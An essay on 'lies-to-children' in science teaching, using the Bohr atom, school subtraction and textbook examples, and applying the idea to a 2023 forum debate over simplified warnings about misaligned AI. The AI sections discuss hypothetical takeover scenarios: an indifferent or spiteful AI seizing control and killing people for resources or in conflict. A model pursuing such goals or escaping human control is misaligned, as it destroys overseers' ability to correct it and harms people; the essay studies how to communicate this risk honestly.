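# Lies-to-children and AI risk campaigns: simplified messages and whether the audience ever gets the correction

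## What is a lie-to-children, and how did it enter the debate about AI risk messages?

A lie-to-children is a statement that a teacher knows is false but tells anyway, because it prepares the learner for a more accurate one. The term comes from two British popular-science writers, the biologist Jack Cohen and the mathematician Ian Stewart, and is mostly used in discussions of science and mathematics teaching. In 2023 it appeared in an argument about how to warn the public of the dangers of artificial intelligence, as a possible excuse for a short, frightening and inaccurate message. Much of the dispute is about whether the audience would ever get the correction, since another teacher can replace the first model in a later school year, but a public campaign may have no later stage.

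### Origin and definition

Cohen and Stewart introduced the idea of lies-to-children in *The Collapse of Chaos* (1994), a book about complexity theory and scientific explanation. They treated these statements as a kind of myth that a culture uses to pass its lore to the next generation in a form that is good enough but not wholly true. In *Figments of Reality* (1997) they went much further, writing that any description human minds can grasp "must be some type of lie-to-children", since the truth is "much too complicated for our limited minds".

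The 1997 remark, taken literally, makes the term useless in a dispute about honesty. Calling a statement a lie-to-children does nothing to excuse it if a university textbook on quantum mechanics also counts as one. The usually quoted definition, from *The Science of Discworld* (1999) by Cohen, Stewart and the comic fantasy novelist Terry Pratchett, is narrower. As reproduced in *Lies-To-Children* on the Discworld & Terry Pratchett Wiki, it describes a lie-to-children as a false statement that "nevertheless leads the child's mind towards a more accurate explanation", which the child can appreciate only after the lie has prepared them for it.

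By the Discworld definition, a lie-to-children must lead towards a better explanation that the child could not reach without it. Parents who tell a child that a stork brought the new baby say something false, perhaps out of kindness or embarrassment, but the story doesn't make human reproduction easier to learn about later, so it is an ordinary lie told to a child. The three authors kept the word "lie" and told readers who might object to it that "it is for the best possible reasons, but it is still a lie".

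Few teachers could prove that a pupil needs the false explanation to grasp the better one, and in practice people use the term more loosely. SERC's *Telling Lies to Children*, a column from a science-education centre at Carleton College in Minnesota, likens lies-to-children to the middle steps of a learning progression, a researched sequence of stages through which pupils' ideas tend to pass. In one such progression, on energy in the carbon cycle, pupils at the second level think of a "vital force" that living things gain from whatever sustains them, and at the third they begin to use "energy" as a scientist would. The column counts both simplifications and "purposeful omissions" among these steps. An omission, unlike a false simplification, says nothing untrue, so a speaker who relies on one needs no excuse for lying. The fans who wrote the wiki's own gloss use the term more loosely still,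 for any explanation that is simple enough, and just accurate enough, to give a beginner a start. They add that there is always time to fill in the detail later.

Pratchett himself was less sure that simplified explanations lead everyone to more accurate ones. In remarks from around the book's publication, which the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reprinted on his blog, he said he liked the idea because "it underlies the way we run our society". He described students who arrive at university with good school results and tutors whose first job is to show them that what they thought was true is true only "for a given value of 'truth'". He mentioned no such tutors for most people, who he said need just "enough" science and get it through metaphors and analogies, which "bite us in the bum" when anyone takes them for the literal truth.

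### The Bohr atom and "you cannot take 3 from 2"

Many pupils first meet the atom as the Danish physicist Niels Bohr described it in 1913. Electrons circle a nucleus on fixed orbits, much as planets circle the sun, and each orbit has its own energy. For hydrogen the energy is −13.6 electronvolts divided by n², where n is 1 for the innermost orbit, 2 for the next, and so on. The teacher draws the orbits as rings, or shells, and fills them from the inside, with two electrons in the first ring and eight in the second. Sodium has eleven electrons, so one is left for the third ring, while chlorine has seventeen, so seven are left, one short of eight. Pupils can then see why an electron passes from sodium to chlorine and why the two charged atoms hold together as table salt.

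The teacher knows that the orbits are false. An electron in an atom follows no path. Quantum mechanics replaces the ring with an orbital, a mathematical description of how likely one is to find the electron at each point around the nucleus. In Bohr's hydrogen atom, the lowest-energy electron stays exactly 0.053 nanometres from the nucleus and has one unit of angular momentum. In the later theory, 0.053 nanometres is only the most probable distance, and the orbital angular momentum is zero. A student who learnt the rings has to give up the orbits but can keep much of the rest. Physicists still use n to label the levels, Bohr's formula for their energies remains an excellent approximation, and the counts of two and eight still account for the salt.

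In the arithmetic example, a small child with two apples tries to remove three and fails, and the teacher gives her the rule that you cannot take 3 from 2. The rule helps when she later subtracts in columns. To work out 52 − 13, she remembers that she cannot take 3 from 2, so she breaks one of the five tens into ten units. She takes 3 from 12, which leaves 9, then one ten from the remaining four, and gets 39. Without the rule, she might take the smaller digit from the larger in each column and write 41. Some years later, a teacher extends the number line below zero, and she learns that 2 − 3 is −1. The rule holds for the counting numbers but is false for subtraction in general.

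D. J. Jeffrey and Robert Corless used this example in a 2001 paper on teaching linear algebra. They wrote that teachers happily tell pupils this "because we are confident that someone will later introduce them to negative numbers". Teachers can be confident because the syllabus covers negative numbers at a stage every pupil is supposed to reach, even if someone else is teaching by then. This is a planned correction, a later stage, fixed in advance, at which someone tells the learner what was wrong with the first model.

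### The message about misaligned AI

A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. Developers train modern systems on data and rewards, and a system can come out of training with goals that only resemble the intended ones. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but campaigners fear that people might be unable to correct or switch off a misaligned system far more capable than any human. They warn the public because they want governments to act before anyone builds one.

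The argument that such a system would kill people does not depend on malice. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, supposed an AI that is completely indifferent to humanity and can serve its goals better with more resources. It could kill everybody without using their bodies, since "consuming the sun works just fine". It could also harvest living things, as long as the biosphere yields more energy than the harvesting uses.

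The one-line version of this is "misaligned AI kills everyone because it doesn't care at all". That line is a first message, the simplified claim as an audience first meets it, and it asserts both an outcome (everyone dies) and a cause (indifference). The claim about the outcome, at least, has spread. In November 2025, Thompson (2025), an economist at the University of Mississippi, opened *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* by calling it conventional wisdom that a misaligned superintelligence will destroy humanity. He then disputed this with a simple model in which, under surprisingly weak conditions, even an acquisitive superintelligence stops short of taking everything.

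Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and some of those who warn of it mean the warning literally. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of extinction, wrote that he did not think he and his colleagues would be comfortable saying "AI is going to kill everyone" if they thought a few humans were likely to be left alive. Someone who believes the warning may be mistaken but is not telling a lie-to-children. The excuse is relevant only to speakers who believe a more accurate claim and give the public a cruder one.

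### The 2023 exchange

The phrase came into the debate on LessWrong, an internet forum for essays and discussion about rationality and AI risk. Nate Soares, who then led the non-profit MIRI, had argued in his essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* that the wish for other minds to flourish, however alien, is itself a human value, and that an AI will not acquire it unless people find a way to instill it. Paul Christiano, who ran another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, had no objection to that narrow thesis, but he objected to the essay's mood, which suggested that an AI would care so little about humans that it would just kill them all. He argued that humans devote well over a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want. A trillionth of an AI's resources might be enough to spare humanity, and he saw no good reason to be nearly certain that an AI would give less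 than that. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist and one of the forum's longest-standing contributors, asked why an AI that might have a trillionth part of kindness might not also have a trillionth part of enjoyment in the suffering of enemies, or in arbitrary power over others. He said that, speaking selfishly, he might prefer death to what an AI with all those desires would do with humanity. Christiano agreed that an AI could well care about people in ways they would hate. He disputed only the claim that it would care so little either way that it would use them for their atoms.

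Dai used the phrase in his next comment. He feared that Christiano's readers would come away too calm. They would hear of a 50% chance of death and a 50% chance of staying alive and well under a slightly kind AI. That gamble would not look so bad compared with an indefinite halt to AI development, under which they would probably die of old age. Dai suggested that the cruder message, that misaligned AI kills everyone because it doesn't care at all, could therefore be "a reasonable lie-to-children (for many audiences)". He thought it gave people a reasonable amount of concern, whereas the full case was "way too complicated and confusing to convey to most people". He listed topics the full case would have to cover, including the chance that people are living in a simulation, bargains between agents who never communicate (acausal trade), the odd inferences people can draw from their own existence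 (anthropics), infinite universes, and futures that contain suffering on an enormous scale (s-risks). He ended by asking whether Christiano found the simplified message too alarming.

Christiano replied that his objection was "that the simplified message is wrong, not that it's too alarming". He thought a 50% chance that misaligned AI kills everyone was practically as alarming as a 95% chance, and a much more reasonable best guess. Being wrong, he said, was bad "for a variety of reasons". He didn't list them there, but his opening comment had given one: a claim of certain death adds little to the case for caution and draws the people who make it into fights in which they look unreasonable. He was unsure whether anyone should "ever be in the business of telling lies-told-to-children to adults", but thought one certainly should not double down on them in the middle of an argument. Even someone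 who approves of lies-to-children in schools can accept that last point, since a teacher who tells a class that electrons run on rings shouldn't keep insisting on it to a colleague who has just brought up orbitals.

Dai, who brought the term into this debate, withdrew it in his next reply. He wrote that he regretted mentioning it because it distracted from his main point. He had been trying to work out why he felt less urge than Christiano to object to Soares's essay. He had not meant to endorse telling lies-to-children to adults, and he recommended nothing to campaigners.

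Dai's main point still stood after the withdrawal, and it is serious. A figure of 50% may be closer to the truth than 95%, but he thought listeners would imagine something far too pleasant for the other half. In that case, a partial correction could leave people further from the right attitude than the crude message had. Christiano was not persuaded. He did not think that misaligned AI was responsible for most of the risk of vast suffering, and he had said explicitly that people would lose control of the future whether or not they died.

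Dai and Christiano also disagreed about how much more alarming a higher chance of death should be. Dai thought it obvious that a 95% chance should be almost twice as alarming as a 50% chance. Christiano estimated that "no control over future, 50% you die" is about 70% as alarming as the same sentence with 90%. A 50% chance is only 56% of a 90% chance, but both versions also include the loss of control, which narrows the gap. His 70% fits a person who considers that loss a little over two fifths as bad as certain death. He said such differences are tiny compared with whether people believe that any of this could happen.

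Other contributors had different intuitions. One thought 50% would motivate people more than 90%, because at 90% there seems little left to save. Another compared the matter to a house that may flood, where past some threshold the owner takes much the same precautions at 30% as at 80%. These are guesses by forum regulars about people quite unlike themselves. Dai conceded that he might be worrying too much about what readers would infer, and suggested trying to find out.

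Christiano later said that he rejected the message's explanation as well as its certainty. He thought that killing people incidentally, out of indifference, was "not most of the reason" an AI might kill them. His 50% estimate also covered deaths in a conflict during the takeover, AIs that cared a little but failed to coordinate on sparing anyone, cases where keeping humans alive took a surprising amount of resources, and spite. If he is right, people who learnt the one-line version would have the wrong explanation even if the prediction came true.

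### The argument from analogy

Dai never turned his remark into an argument, and he would presumably reject the conclusion below. The reasoning that it invites is easy enough to reconstruct:

1. A teacher may tell pupils something she knows to be false if the accurate account is beyond them for now and the falsehood prepares them for it.
2. The accurate account of what a misaligned AI would do to people is beyond most of the public.
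3. "Misaligned AI kills everyone because it doesn't care at all" is inaccurate, but it leaves people about as worried as they ought to be.
4. The public stands to campaigners as pupils stand to a teacher.
5. So campaigners may tell the public that misaligned AI kills everyone because it doesn't care at all.

The wording shifts between the first premise and the third. The classroom falsehood is allowed because it prepares pupils to understand something, while the campaign's falsehood only produces a suitable amount of worry. A person can have the right amount of worry for a reason that makes the better account harder to understand. The chemistry student kept her electron counts when she moved on to the better account. Someone who has learnt that the danger of AI lies in indifference will have to unlearn that before she can follow Dai's fears about cruelty or Christiano's about war, and it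 is not obvious what she keeps beyond the idea that AI is dangerous.

A defender might answer this by arguing that alarm is itself a preparation, since frightened people go on to read more. Even then, to extend the permission from the school to the campaign, the list needs the further premise that someone will later tell the people who heard the first message what was wrong with it. "For now" and "prepares" both refer to a later lesson, and without that lesson the pupil has a false belief that her teacher gave her on purpose. The omission is easy to miss because a school's syllabus supplies the correction, so hardly anyone mentions it. Jeffrey and Corless did mention it, and in their sentence it is the whole justification.

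One possible reply is that the correction never mattered. Many adults left school believing that electrons circle the nucleus in rings, never learned about orbitals, and came to no harm. This is close to Pratchett's remark that most people need just "enough". The reply has some force, but it replaces the first premise with a much bolder one, that people who know better may permanently leave others with a useful falsehood. Everyone readily accepts "you cannot take 3 from 2", but that doesn't support the bolder premise, because children who are told this go on to learn about negative numbers.

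Dai's reason for simplifying the message makes the missing premise harder to supply. A teacher puts off teaching orbitals because her pupils are not ready for them yet. Dai thought the full case about AI was simply too complicated and confusing for most people. If he was right, most of the audience would be no readier for the correction later than they were for the truth at the start.

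## What makes a knowingly false model acceptable in a classroom?

### Is it a lie at all?

Some teachers see no need to excuse a lie-to-children because they don't consider it a lie. When the geophysicist Kim Kastens and her 15-year-old daughter Dana Chayes published their column on the SERC site, a reader objected that an approximation is an attempt to understand something, and that people who already distrust science would take the word "lie" literally. Kastens (2011), in *But should we call them "lies"?*, found two definitions online: one counts any intentionally false statement as a lie, while the other also requires an intent to deceive. She thought Pratchett and his co-authors' use of the word was probably justified under the first definition but hard to defend under the second.

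Philosophers are divided on much the same point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition, on which a person lies if she tells someone something she believes is false, intending him to believe it. Other philosophers don't require an intention to deceive. For them, it is enough that she asserts what she believes is false, or vouches for its truth. The two camps disagree about a few strange cases, such as a student who denies cheating when he knows that the dean won't believe him but punishes only those who confess. A teacher who dictates a textbook sentence that she and the whole class know is wrong, because the examiners want it, is in a similar position.

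An ordinary lie-to-children is a lie on either definition. A teacher who tells seven-year-olds that they cannot take 3 from 2 asserts it and wants them to believe it. She might protest that she meant only the counting numbers, but the children know of no others and cannot tell that she is restricting her claim. Her good motive makes it a white lie, which is still a lie. A teacher who says "let's picture the atom as a small solar system, though it isn't one" has not lied on either definition, and neither has one who merely leaves something out. The choice of definition therefore matters less than whether the class knows what kind of statement it is hearing.

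A few philosophers define lying in a way that excludes false statements to children. Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, held that a lie violates the hearer's right to judge freely, and that nobody can lie to children because they lack that right. Alan Donagan's 1977 definition similarly requires the hearer to be a fully responsible and rational person. Critics find such definitions lax because they let a speaker escape blame for a deception by renaming it. The definitions also don't help anyone who addresses adults, since the same statement would be a lie if told to an adult class.

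Grotius had another exemption that does cover adults. He thought that telling someone an untruth isn't lying if that person has consented to hear untruths, either openly or tacitly because he gains by it. Physics undergraduates may have given this tacit consent, but only if they know that their courses begin with models that later courses replace.

### Significance instead of truth

Schools teach some things that are false, although most people assume they should teach only what is true. Slater (2008), in *How to Justify Teaching False Science*, argued that philosophy can only partly resolve this conflict. Many truths are too trivial to teach, so teachers look for significant ones. Slater argued that significance is what matters, and that a false theory can have it too. In his view, science teaching should aim first to show pupils how science works as a human endeavour and what sorts of facts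 scientists look for, and only second to give them a stock of facts about the world.

Bohr's atom serves that aim well. Bohr assumed that an electron's angular momentum comes only in fixed amounts. Other physicists wondered why, and this led them to the wave model that replaced his. A pupil who follows this history learns how one theory replaces another, and that an impressive theory may still be false. She learns neither if her teacher draws the rings on the board and says that this is what an atom looks like. Slater therefore wanted teachers to present false theories as false, in their historical context.

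Slater also rejected several easier excuses for teaching a false theory, and *The Value of False Theories in Science Education* (Bhakthavatsalam, 2019) summarises and mostly rejects them too. In Slater's view, a false theory's social usefulness doesn't justify teaching it, and neither does the complexity of the better theory on its own. Dai's remark about AI suggested both reasons, that the crude message would leave people suitably worried and that the full case was too complicated for them. Slater didn't think calling Newton's mechanics approximately true solved the problem either, since anyone who defends teaching it still has to face the fact that it is false.

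Bhakthavatsalam, a philosopher of science, found Slater's positive case too thin and offered five reasons of her own. The most relevant to lies-to-children is that a false theory can give real understanding. Her example is Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom, which came before Bohr's and in which electrons can circle the nucleus in any orbit. A circling charge should lose energy, so the electrons would spiral inwards and matter as we know it could not exist. Pupils who work this out understand one way that atoms could not be. The model is also partly right, since atoms do have a small, positively charged nucleus with electrons around it. She borrows a comparison from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, in which a child who thinks humans descended from apes is wrong but understands more than one who thinks they descended from butterflies.

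Her other reasons excuse fewer falsehoods than they might seem to. She agrees with Slater that old theories teach pupils how scientists revise their ideas. She adds that such theories often resemble what children already think, for instance that anything moving needs a force to keep it going, and that it may reassure a child to hear that eminent scientists once thought so too. She also wants pupils to meet false models because scientists use them all the time, and to study anti-scientific ideas such as intelligent design so that they can answer them. But a teacher who covers intelligent design so that pupils can refute it isn't lying to them, and everyone in a physics lesson knows that frictionless planes don't exist.

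Bhakthavatsalam does disagree with Slater about when to tell pupils that a theory is false. She thinks that students who hear this too early may not take the theory seriously enough to master it, so a teacher may wait until they have. This is a reasonable guess about psychology, but her paper is theoretical and offers no test of it. She goes further and says that even a pupil who never gets beyond Rutherford's atom has a partial understanding, which is better than none. In this case she recommends that teachers say the atom is "something like what the theory says". That is true, so her argument is less a defence of uncorrected falsehood than it looks.

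### Caricatures and myths

Telling students "it is something like this" is only as useful as the likeness is good, and some false models resemble the truth in ways that don't matter. The clearest account of what separates good likenesses from bad ones comes from the teaching of philosophy. Undergraduates usually learn that seventeenth- and eighteenth-century philosophers were either rationalists, such as Descartes, who based knowledge on reason, or empiricists, such as Locke, who based it on experience, until Kant combined the two views. Vanzo (2015), in *Teaching Early Modern Philosophy*, observes that most survey courses still follow this story, although many scholars now reject it.

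Walsh and Currie (2015), in *Caricatures, Myths, and White Lies*, accept that teachers have to distort the past a little. They call a distortion a caricature if it improves students' understanding of the past or makes no difference to it, and a myth if it damages that understanding. They think a teacher should not tell a myth, even if it has other benefits, such as practice in philosophical argument. They count the tale of rationalists and empiricists as a myth. Vanzo puts their test in terms of core truths, which specialists identify as essential for understanding a period. A caricature does not distort these truths.

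Walsh and Currie took their account from Michael Strevens, a philosopher of science who holds that a good idealisation misstates only what makes no difference to the thing being explained. A physicist can ignore the air when explaining how a stone falls, but not when explaining how a feather does. By this standard, whether a false model is acceptable depends on the lesson. A diagram that places electrons in rings is false, but this hardly matters in a lesson on table salt, where the explanation depends only on the number of electrons. The same diagram would mislead pupils in a lesson on how electrons behave.

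The claim "Misaligned AI kills everyone because it doesn't care at all" is a caricature if the AI's motive is a detail, but a myth if people need to know the motive to understand the danger. Christiano plainly thought the motive was more than a detail. A history teacher in doubt can ask what specialists consider essential, but AI specialists disagree about that too.

### Omission, and what the next teacher must unteach

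Kastens and Chayes advised teachers to leave something out rather than say something untrue. A primary-school teacher can say that the moon causes the tides and not mention the sun, whose influence is about half as great. A later teacher can then add the sun by saying that there is more to it. If the earlier lesson had been false, she would have to tell the class that it was "not quite right", and they would have to unlearn it.

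Kastens and Chayes give subtraction as their example of the worse kind of lie. Chayes remembered first catching a teacher in one when the teacher told her second-grade class that nobody can subtract a large number from a smaller one. Kastens and Chayes therefore object to a rule that the mathematicians Jeffrey and Corless said they were happy to tell. Jeffrey and Corless asked only whether someone would correct it later, while Kastens and Chayes also considered how difficult the correction would be.

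Kastens later softened this rule. In 2013, the education researchers Ravit Duncan and Ann Rivet argued in *Science* that curriculum writers should not shy away from inaccurate ideas that serve as stepping stones, provided they explain what makes each one useful. Kastens wrote in a comment under the column that she was inclined to agree. The "vital force" that pupils pass through on the way to understanding energy would be one such idea, and someone has to unteach it too. Her rule is best read as a preference that evidence about how pupils learn can override.

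Haan, a physicist at Calvin College in Michigan, recalled in *Why I Teach My Students Things that are Incorrect* (1999) that he began his career by refusing to teach anything false. If a topic was too hard, he taught only part of it. A teacher can say, for instance, that the nucleus holds its electrons and that atoms have states of different energy, and stop there. Haan could find nothing wrong in that, but he came to fear that students learnt "empty verbalism", or attached the words to a private picture of the atom that their teacher never saw. He thought they would be much better off with the whole of Bohr's model.

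Haan had only his own classes to go on, but his worry is fair. A true statement can leave a gap that the pupil fills with something false. Leaving the sun's pull out of an explanation of the tides is harmless because a child who hears only about the moon has no mistaken idea about the sun's pull to fill the gap. Pupils have no experience of atoms to draw on, so they might fill a gap there with almost anything.

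### Telling the class

Haan also tried adding disclaimers, telling students that mass is conserved, but not strictly. From their journals and exams, he concluded that the disclaimers confused them more often than not. Although this seems to support Bhakthavatsalam's advice to wait, Haan now spends some class time on what a model is, then teaches the solar-system atom as a model, without claiming that it is the final word. His students know from the start that they are learning a model, and they don't have to hear what is wrong with it at every step.

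Gerald Sussman, a computer scientist at MIT, did something similar in *Procedures and Processes; Substitution Model*, a well-known lecture from the programming course he taught with Hal Abelson. He wanted students to be able to predict what a program will do. His first program adds the squares of two numbers, x and y. To work out the result for 3 and 4, the student replaces x with 3 and y with 4 in the program's definition and gets the square of 3 plus the square of 4. She then replaces each square with a product, 3 × 3 + 4 × 4, and gets 9 + 16, or 25.

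A real computer need not rewrite expressions in this way, and Sussman said beforehand that whether it did was "completely irrelevant at this moment". He told the class that the model would be accurate for most of their work over the next few days, but that the illusion would eventually become impossible to keep up and they would then move on to more detailed models. For now, he said, they should think about the model "religiously". The model fails when a program can change the value of a variable. If a counter returns 1 the first time and 2 the next, the student has no fixed number to substitute. Sussman evidently saw no conflict between admitting that a model is false and asking students to use it wholeheartedly. Nobody measured whether his warning made the class learn any less.

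Donald Knuth gave his readers the same kind of warning in the preface to *The TeXbook*, his manual for TeX, the typesetting program he wrote. He admitted that the manual doesn't always tell the truth. The early chapters state rules that aren't strictly true, because Knuth thought this "technique of deliberate lying" would make the ideas easier to learn. The blog post *Make things simpler than possible* (2024) gives a much earlier example from Dante, who told the readers of a treatise on water and earth, around 1320, that two of his own diagrams were false.

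*A look at complaints about The TEXbook* (Wermuth, 2025) follows one of Knuth's lies through the book. On page 64, Knuth says that everything on a typeset page consists of boxes pasted together. On page 69, he explains that the space between words is "glue" rather than a box, and that it can stretch or shrink to make the right-hand margin straight. On page 95, he admits that boxes and glue "aren't the whole story" and lists what else goes into a line.

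Angela Barden, who compared several TeX manuals, wondered whether to blame the author for her typesetting mistakes. Wermuth defends Knuth and points out that a word like "normally" often keeps a rule from being false, but he is convinced that beginners forget the qualification and remember only the inexact rule. He recommends reading the book again. Beginners may have to, because the admission on page 95 is among advanced paragraphs that Knuth marks with a dangerous-bend road sign and advises newcomers to skip. A beginner who follows that advice and reads the book once will see the warning in the preface but miss the correction.

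### Five conditions

None of these writers gives a complete list of what makes a false model acceptable, but their arguments together suggest five conditions. Some of the writers would dispute parts of this combined list.

1. The speaker knows a better model.
2. The learner benefits, by coming to understand the subject better.
3. The speaker announces the simplification, or the learner has reason to expect one.
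4. There is a planned correction.
5. Little depends on the false model in the meantime.

A pupil's awkward question can show the need for a better model. Chayes learnt that raindrops act like prisms and make a rainbow, and wondered why so many prisms make only one. A teacher who knows the optics can answer that each drop sends out red and violet light at slightly different angles, so an observer sees red from the drops in one band of sky and violet from those a little lower. A comment on the SERC column describes a fourth-grade teacher who told her class that lightning is caused by two clouds bumping together. The commenter suspected that such teachers don't know the answer and can't bring themselves to admit it. If so, they can't have chosen the story because it leads to a better explanation.

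The subtraction rule benefits the learner because it stops her from writing 41 as the answer to 52 − 13. If Walsh and Currie are right, believing the tale of rationalists and empiricists doesn't benefit students, because they come away understanding the period less well. The tale does give them good practice in argument, but they would get the same practice without believing it if their lecturer told them that the two schools are largely a later invention.

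Knuth and Sussman both announced their simplifications, but Kastens once didn't, which annoyed her. She was helping eighth graders with a question about which particles settle first as the velocity of a stream decreases, when someone asked what "velocity" meant. She said it means speed and wrote that on the board. She knew this was wrong, because velocity also has a direction, but it wasn't the right time to teach vectors. She could have said something true in a few seconds instead. Kastens later thought of two ways to do this. She could have replaced "velocity" with "speed" in the question and defined nothing, or said, "This isn't the whole story, but here's a way to start thinking about it." A reader suggested a third, "velocity is like speed".

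The subtraction rule usually fails the same test. Seven-year-olds don't expect their teacher to simplify, and few teachers warn them. The fix is as easy as it was for Kastens, since "with the numbers we have so far, you cannot take 3 from 2" is true and helps just as much with column subtraction.

The clearest example of a planned correction is still the introduction of negative numbers later in the syllabus. But a planned correction doesn't help a pupil who gives up physics after learning Rutherford's model of the atom. Bhakthavatsalam would teach her the model anyway, and this seems right if the teacher says that the atom is something like the model. If the teacher says flatly that electrons orbit the nucleus, the pupil keeps a false belief for life, with no hint that she should doubt it.

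The harm a false model can do depends on how it is used. Sussman's students could safely believe in substitution because the computer ran their programs correctly whatever they thought it was doing. The resistor he compares it with is a riskier case. Ohm's law, the rule that voltage equals current times resistance, holds only while the current is modest. A 100-ohm resistor that can safely give off a quarter of a watt reaches that limit at 5 volts, when it carries a twentieth of an ampere. At 50 volts the law predicts half an ampere and therefore 25 watts, a hundred times the limit, and the resistor burns out. Believing the law is exact does no harm to someone who only uses it in homework problems, but someone who builds a power supply on that belief may start a fire.

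A false explanation can be dangerous even when it supports good advice. The SERC commenter who reported the story about the clouds also found that practically all his students thought rubber tyres make a car fairly safe in a thunderstorm. It is actually the car's metal body that protects the people inside, by carrying the current around them. A student who believes in the tyres will rightly stay in a car, but may feel just as safe on a motorcycle. Part of Christiano's complaint about the one-line AI message was similar. If he was right about the likely causes, an AI that showed some interest in people might falsely reassure someone who feared only an indifferent one.

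How strictly these conditions apply depends on the classroom, because a warning that the model is false and a later correction can partly substitute for each other. An undergraduate who knows that a model is false can look for a better one herself if the course never teaches it. A small child may not understand the warning, so she relies on a later teacher to correct the model. Teaching her, without a warning, that a larger number can't be subtracted from a smaller one is acceptable only if the planned lesson on negative numbers reaches her and changes what she believes.

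## Do pupils get the correction?

Nearly all pupils are still studying mathematics when the correction to the subtraction rule comes, because schools teach negative numbers while the subject is compulsory. But pupils in England learn the Bohr atom for the exams they take at 16, and its replacement is taught in a course that most of them never start.

### Of 100 pupils who learn the Bohr atom

AQA is one of the four boards that set GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16. Its *Chemistry subject content* traces the history of the atom from tiny, indivisible spheres to the "plum pudding", a ball of positive charge with electrons stuck in it, and then to the nucleus. Next is Bohr, who suggested that electrons orbit the nucleus "at specific distances" and whose calculations agreed with experiment. The history then covers protons and neutrons, but not the theory that replaced Bohr's orbits.

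Schools first teach orbitals for A-levels, the exams that students take at 18 in a few subjects of their choice. AQA includes s, p and d orbitals in A-level chemistry, and *Electron structure*, a teaching plan from Balcarras School in Gloucestershire, puts them in the first term of the two-year course.

The entry figures come from *Provisional entries for GCSE, AS and A level* (2026), a yearly count by Ofqual, England's exams regulator. In 2024 schools entered 174,745 pupils for GCSE chemistry as a separate subject. They also made 926,750 entries for combined science, which covers biology, chemistry and physics. Combined science is worth two GCSEs, and Ofqual counts each entry twice, according to its *Background information for provisional entries for GCSE, AS and A level* (2026). Those entries therefore represent 463,375 pupils, bringing the total to about 638,000. Two years later, when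 most of them were 18, schools made 61,910 entries for A-level chemistry.

About 10% of pupils who learn the Bohr atom at school go on to the course that teaches its replacement (61,910 / 638,000 = 9.7%).

The figure is rough. It assumes that the other three boards' pupils learn the same model of the atom as AQA's. It leaves out vocational science courses, some of which may cover orbitals, and students who took the first term of A-level chemistry and then dropped it. A-level physics had 42,765 entries, or about 7 for every 100 GCSE pupils. Even if that course also replaced Bohr's model, and no student took both subjects, the total would be only 16 per 100. The share is not growing either, since chemistry entries rose by 3.4% between 2025 and 2026 while the number of 18-year-olds rose by 4.3%.

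Far more American pupils take chemistry. NCES's *Percentage of public and private high school graduates* (2021), a table from the US education department's statistics centre, shows that 76.1% of 2019 graduates had completed a chemistry course, up from 51.4% in 1990. For physics the share was 39.5%, up from 22.9%. But these percentages come from school transcripts, which don't record which models teachers used. In *Why we should teach the Bohr model and how to teach it*, the physics-education researchers McKagan, Perkins and Wieman (2007) wrote that American students usually meet quantum models of the atom only in advanced college courses. They added that the national science standards required pupils to know that electrons surround the nucleus, but didn't mention which model of the electrons to use. An American who has passed chemistry may therefore have been taught the Bohr atom twice without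 ever being taught the model that replaced it.

### What the other ten learn

A-level students may not learn what was wrong with the rings. AQA expects them to know which orbitals the electrons of a given atom fill, and to "appreciate" that knowledge of atomic structure has evolved. The plan from Balcarras School describes an orbital as a region around the nucleus that can hold up to two electrons. A student could learn all of that and still picture the rings, with the orbitals as smaller compartments inside them.

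The chemistry educator Keith Taber found that some secondary students confused orbitals with planetary orbits or with concentric shells. Several also saw no need for fixed energy levels, because they had never noticed anything wrong with the planetary atom. *Insights into teaching quantum mechanics in secondary and lower undergraduate education* (Krijtenburg-Lewerissa, Pol and colleagues, 2017) reviews 74 articles, including Taber's work. Most of those on models of the atom reported that students find it hard to let go of Bohr's planetary model. In one of them, Ke and colleagues sorted the answers of 140 undergraduates into three stages. In the earliest stage, the electron moves in a circle. In the middle stage, it follows a wavy path, as though the student had added the new theory to the old picture. The electron's position becomes uncertain only in the last stage.

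Kalkanis and colleagues, whose work is also in the review, blamed the students' belief that whatever they had learnt earlier was scientifically correct. If they were right, part of the trouble comes from teachers not saying that they are simplifying. Sen noticed that students describe photons more scientifically than electrons, and thought this was because photons come later in the curriculum, leaving less time to form wrong ideas about them. That is suggestive, but photons and electrons also differ in other ways.

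### Should teachers skip Bohr?

In 1992 two German researchers, Helmut Fischler and Michael Lichtfeldt, concluded that teachers should avoid Bohr's model when they teach the hydrogen atom. They had designed a high-school course that left it out, and compared 11 classes that took their course with 14 that took a more standard one. They asked roughly 100 students in each group why atoms are stable. In the new course, 68% based their answer on the uncertainty principle, the rule that a particle confined to a small space cannot have a sharply defined momentum, compared with 7% in the standard course. The researchers also judged that 67% of the students in the new course had changed their ideas satisfactorily or completely, compared with 2% in the standard course.

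McKagan and colleagues thought these results were weak evidence that the Bohr atom hinders learning, though other researchers often cite them as proof. Fischler and Lichtfeldt hadn't described the standard course, so any other difference between the two courses could explain the gap. They also hadn't explained how they decided whose ideas had changed, and they treated the uncertainty principle as the only correct explanation of why atoms are stable, which presumably helped the students whose course was built around it.

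McKagan and her colleagues wanted to compare a course that taught Bohr's model with one that didn't, but they couldn't persuade anyone who taught modern physics at the University of Colorado to leave it out. They asked instead whether most students in a well-designed course that included Bohr would end up with Erwin Schrödinger's later model, in which the electron is a cloud of probability. In each of four semesters from autumn 2005 to spring 2007, the final exam asked the students, who were engineering majors, to describe a hydrogen atom in its lowest energy state and to draw a diagram showing how to think accurately about the electron's distance from the nucleus. The question didn't mention models, but students had to choose one to draw the diagram, because Bohr's electron stays at a single distance and Schrödinger's is spread over many.

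| Semester | Answers | Used only Bohr's model | Used Schrödinger's model, alone or with another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2005 | 179 | 23% | 72% |
| Spring 2006 | 175 | 29% | 60% |
| Autumn 2006 and spring 2007 | 90 and 147 | 13–16% | 76–80% |

The first two results disappointed the researchers. These students had just spent a semester on modern physics, yet about a quarter still described only Bohr's atom. Even the 72% was probably inflated, because that year's question had a second part that students could answer only with Schrödinger's model, which may have reminded some of them to mention it.

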